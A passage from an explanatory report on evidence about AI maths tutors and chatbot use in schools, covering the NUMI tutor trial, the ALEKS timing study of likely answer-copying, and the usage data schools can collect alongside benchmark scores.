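- a "mastery" rule that required three correct answers in a row before moving on, or no such rule

Without the tutor, pupils saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. The tutor instead gave them an interactive walkthrough after their first mistake, and let them ask for a hint about the first step before trying a question. The table shows averages for the first exercise, calculated from the published effects.

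| Version | Questions completed | Pupils with three right in a row | Minutes on the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 5.2 | 30% | 9.0 |
| AI tutor | 4.2 | 28% | 10.6 |
| Mastery rule | 9.8 | 58% | 15.7 |
| AI tutor and mastery rule | 6.9 | 57% | 16.9 |

The tutor slowed pupils down, but they recovered better from mistakes. After a mistake, pupils with both the mastery rule and the tutor got the next question right 8.5 percentage points more often than those with the mastery rule alone. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These comparisons are less reliable than the randomised ones, because the tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes.

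A week later, pupils took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic. Among pupils with the mastery rule, 40.2% of those who had used the tutor correctly answered the practised question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of the others (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the other topic. The result is encouraging, but it depends on which outcome is used. If both exercises are combined and the score on the unpractised topic is subtracted, the advantage is about 0.03 questions out of two, well within what chance could produce.

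The mastery rule alone nearly doubled the share of pupils who answered three questions in a row correctly, but it produced no gain a week later. A school that looked only at the platform's mastery records would have considered the rule a great success.

FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the tutor helped mostly on the easiest questions. This may be partly because pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and had less time for the harder second exercise.

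The results may carry over to high school only in part. The pupils in this experiment were about 13 on average and worked for one lesson with a teacher in the room, whereas a 16-year-old doing homework can open another chatbot as soon as the tutor withholds the answer. A walkthrough might still help older pupils in the same way, since they can also skim a worked solution without finding their own mistake. But in the Turkish high-school trial, a tutor that withheld answers did not raise exam scores, so NUMI's small gain needs testing with older pupils before a school relies on it.

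### Word problems and graph problems after ChatGPT

When pupils use a general chatbot for homework, the school's software has no record of it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for indirect signs in ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They analysed 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025. Their inference has four steps:

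1. Courses on ALEKS contain both word problems and graph problems. A weaker year group or a change to the platform should affect the time spent on both.
2. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graph problem is harder to hand over, because the student still has to draw the graph in ALEKS.
3. If students use chatbots to skip the work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap should then grow as more students take up the habit.
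4. The gap should disappear when someone supervises the work.

To measure the gap, the researchers fitted the model

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × W × t,

where W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and t counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. For high-school courses β is −0.0341. After eleven quarters, the relative change in time is therefore e^(11 × −0.0341) − 1, or −31%.

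| Course level | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College algebra | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Time on graph problems stayed stable. The estimated size of the drop depends on the statistical model. For high school, assuming a single drop instead of a steady decline gives 14%, which is closer to an average over the whole period. Correcting for an earlier trend, in which time per word problem had been rising slightly, gives 37%.

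The typical pupil may not have sped up at all. If copying an answer takes 20 seconds instead of four minutes, copying about 15% of word problems would be enough to produce the whole fall. (The model averages logarithms, and 0.15 × ln 12 is about 0.37, the same as 11 × 0.0341.)

### Supervised and unsupervised tests

To study the effect of supervision, the researchers used separate data from ALEKS placement tests, which colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Students took some of these tests in a testing centre with a supervisor and others remotely without one. The table shows the changes for word problems relative to graph problems, again after eleven quarters.

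| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | About 0% | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Students' results on word problems got worse in supervised work and better in unsupervised work. Weaker teaching or a change in the curriculum is unlikely to explain both changes. The researchers conclude that students had used AI to get through their practice and had learned less from practising as a result.

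If 80% of answers were correct, a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer would lower that share to 75%, because the odds would drop from 4:1 to 3:1. FutureEd reports a fall from about 80% to 60% correct and equates it with the 25%, but a fall that large would cut the odds by more than 60%. The 25% estimate is imprecise. It comes from 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

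Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. Answer websites or help from friends could also speed up unsupervised word problems, though neither would explain why the change began with ChatGPT. Supervised and unsupervised students may also differ in other ways. The students whose practice times fell are different people from those who did worse on the placement tests, so the study can't show whether students who copied answers later forgot the material. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

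The study gives good evidence that high-school pupils now spend less time on problems that are easy to paste into an AI tool, and AI is the most likely reason. They could plausibly be learning less as a result, given the harm that Bastani and colleagues found from unrestricted GPT-4. The study doesn't show this, because it has no supervised tests of these pupils and no measure of what they remembered.

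### One reply, two uses

Suppose two pupils ask a chatbot which value of k gives x² − 6x + k = 0 equal roots, and both get k = 9 with a full solution in three seconds. One has already worked the problem and got −9, and uses the solution to find the mistake. The other pastes in the question, copies the 9 and moves on. The model's accuracy and response time are the same in both cases.

Higher accuracy and faster responses make the tool more useful to the first pupil and copying more attractive to the second. A pupil who copies from a model that is often wrong risks losing marks, and so has some reason to check its answers. A fast model that is nearly always right removes that reason. A benchmark score can't show which kind of use is more common in a school.

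The time a pupil spends on an exercise is a little more informative than the model's response time, but more time isn't always a good sign. NUMI's mastery rule added almost seven minutes to the first exercise without improving results a week later.

Faster replies may still help pupils who are willing to work with a tutor. NUMI ran slowly early in the week of the experiment, and the tutor's effect on recovery from mistakes was larger on the later, faster days. Different classes used it on different days, so this is only weak evidence that faster replies helped.

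Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates whose university added an optional AI tutor to its courses. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the university's learning platform by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities. The courses ranged well beyond mathematics, but the result is a reason not to assume that an optional tutor is harmless.

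### The case for quick, correct help

AI can save pupils time without reducing what they learn. A pupil who spends ten minutes looking for a lost minus sign may learn little from it, and could use the time for three more problems. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students had to learn unfamiliar material and show their understanding in writing and tests. Those with access to AI learned more, although both groups spent about the same total time. The AI group reported spending a smaller share of it on writing (by 5.3 percentage points) and a larger share on reading and searching for information (by 4.4). These tasks differ from mathematics homework, where pupils usually learn by working out the solution, but the experiment shows that AI can shift effort towards more useful work.

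The argument is stronger for pupils who have no other help, because even a gain much smaller than a tutor's would be worth having for a family that can't pay for one. According to Oreopoulos and Low, intensive human tutoring raises achievement by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but often costs several thousand dollars per pupil, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15. They also cite an experiment in eleven schools in Ghana, where pupils who used a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations.

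However, the Ghanaian pupils had set times to use the tutor, and pupils who most need help are often the least likely to ask for it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 800 papers available by October 2025, of which only 20 had strong causal evidence. Pupils generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. The review suggests that good AI tools could narrow achievement gaps if poorer school districts can afford them.

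It is reasonable to want quick help from a tool, especially where pupils would otherwise have none. A school would do best to give the tool a fixed place in lessons, after pupils have tried a problem themselves, and then check whether pupils use it that way.

### Usage data to collect with a benchmark score

A school trying out a tool can ask the supplier for most of these data, and collect the rest itself:

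- the share of all pupils with access who use the tool each week, and the median time they spend on it, counting those who never open it as zero
- the share of mistakes after which a pupil gets help from the tutor, and who starts the conversation
- whether the pupil tried the problem before asking
- the share of messages that contain a question or a step of reasoning, based on a sample that a teacher has read
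- how often the tutor gives the final answer before the pupil has tried
- whether the pupil gets the next problem right without help
- the time pupils spend on each problem, with separate figures for lessons and homework, and for problems that are easy and hard to paste into a chatbot
- marks on a short supervised test about a week later, next to marks for homework on the same topic

Khan Academy already measures much of this in its Khanmigo experiments. In one experiment, giving Khanmigo a summary of the pupil's recent exercises raised correct answers on the next problem by 3.4%, across 608,000 conversations. Such results count only pupils who had a conversation, so a school also needs to know how many pupils never started one.

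Asking pupils whether they use other chatbots is less reliable than comparing their homework with their supervised work. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates that Rismanchian and colleagues cite, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. If homework marks on word problems rise while supervised marks fall, pupils are probably copying.

Schools should also be wary of a supplier that reports results only for pupils who used its tool as recommended. With Goblins' half-hour threshold, such a report would cover 6% of the pupils.
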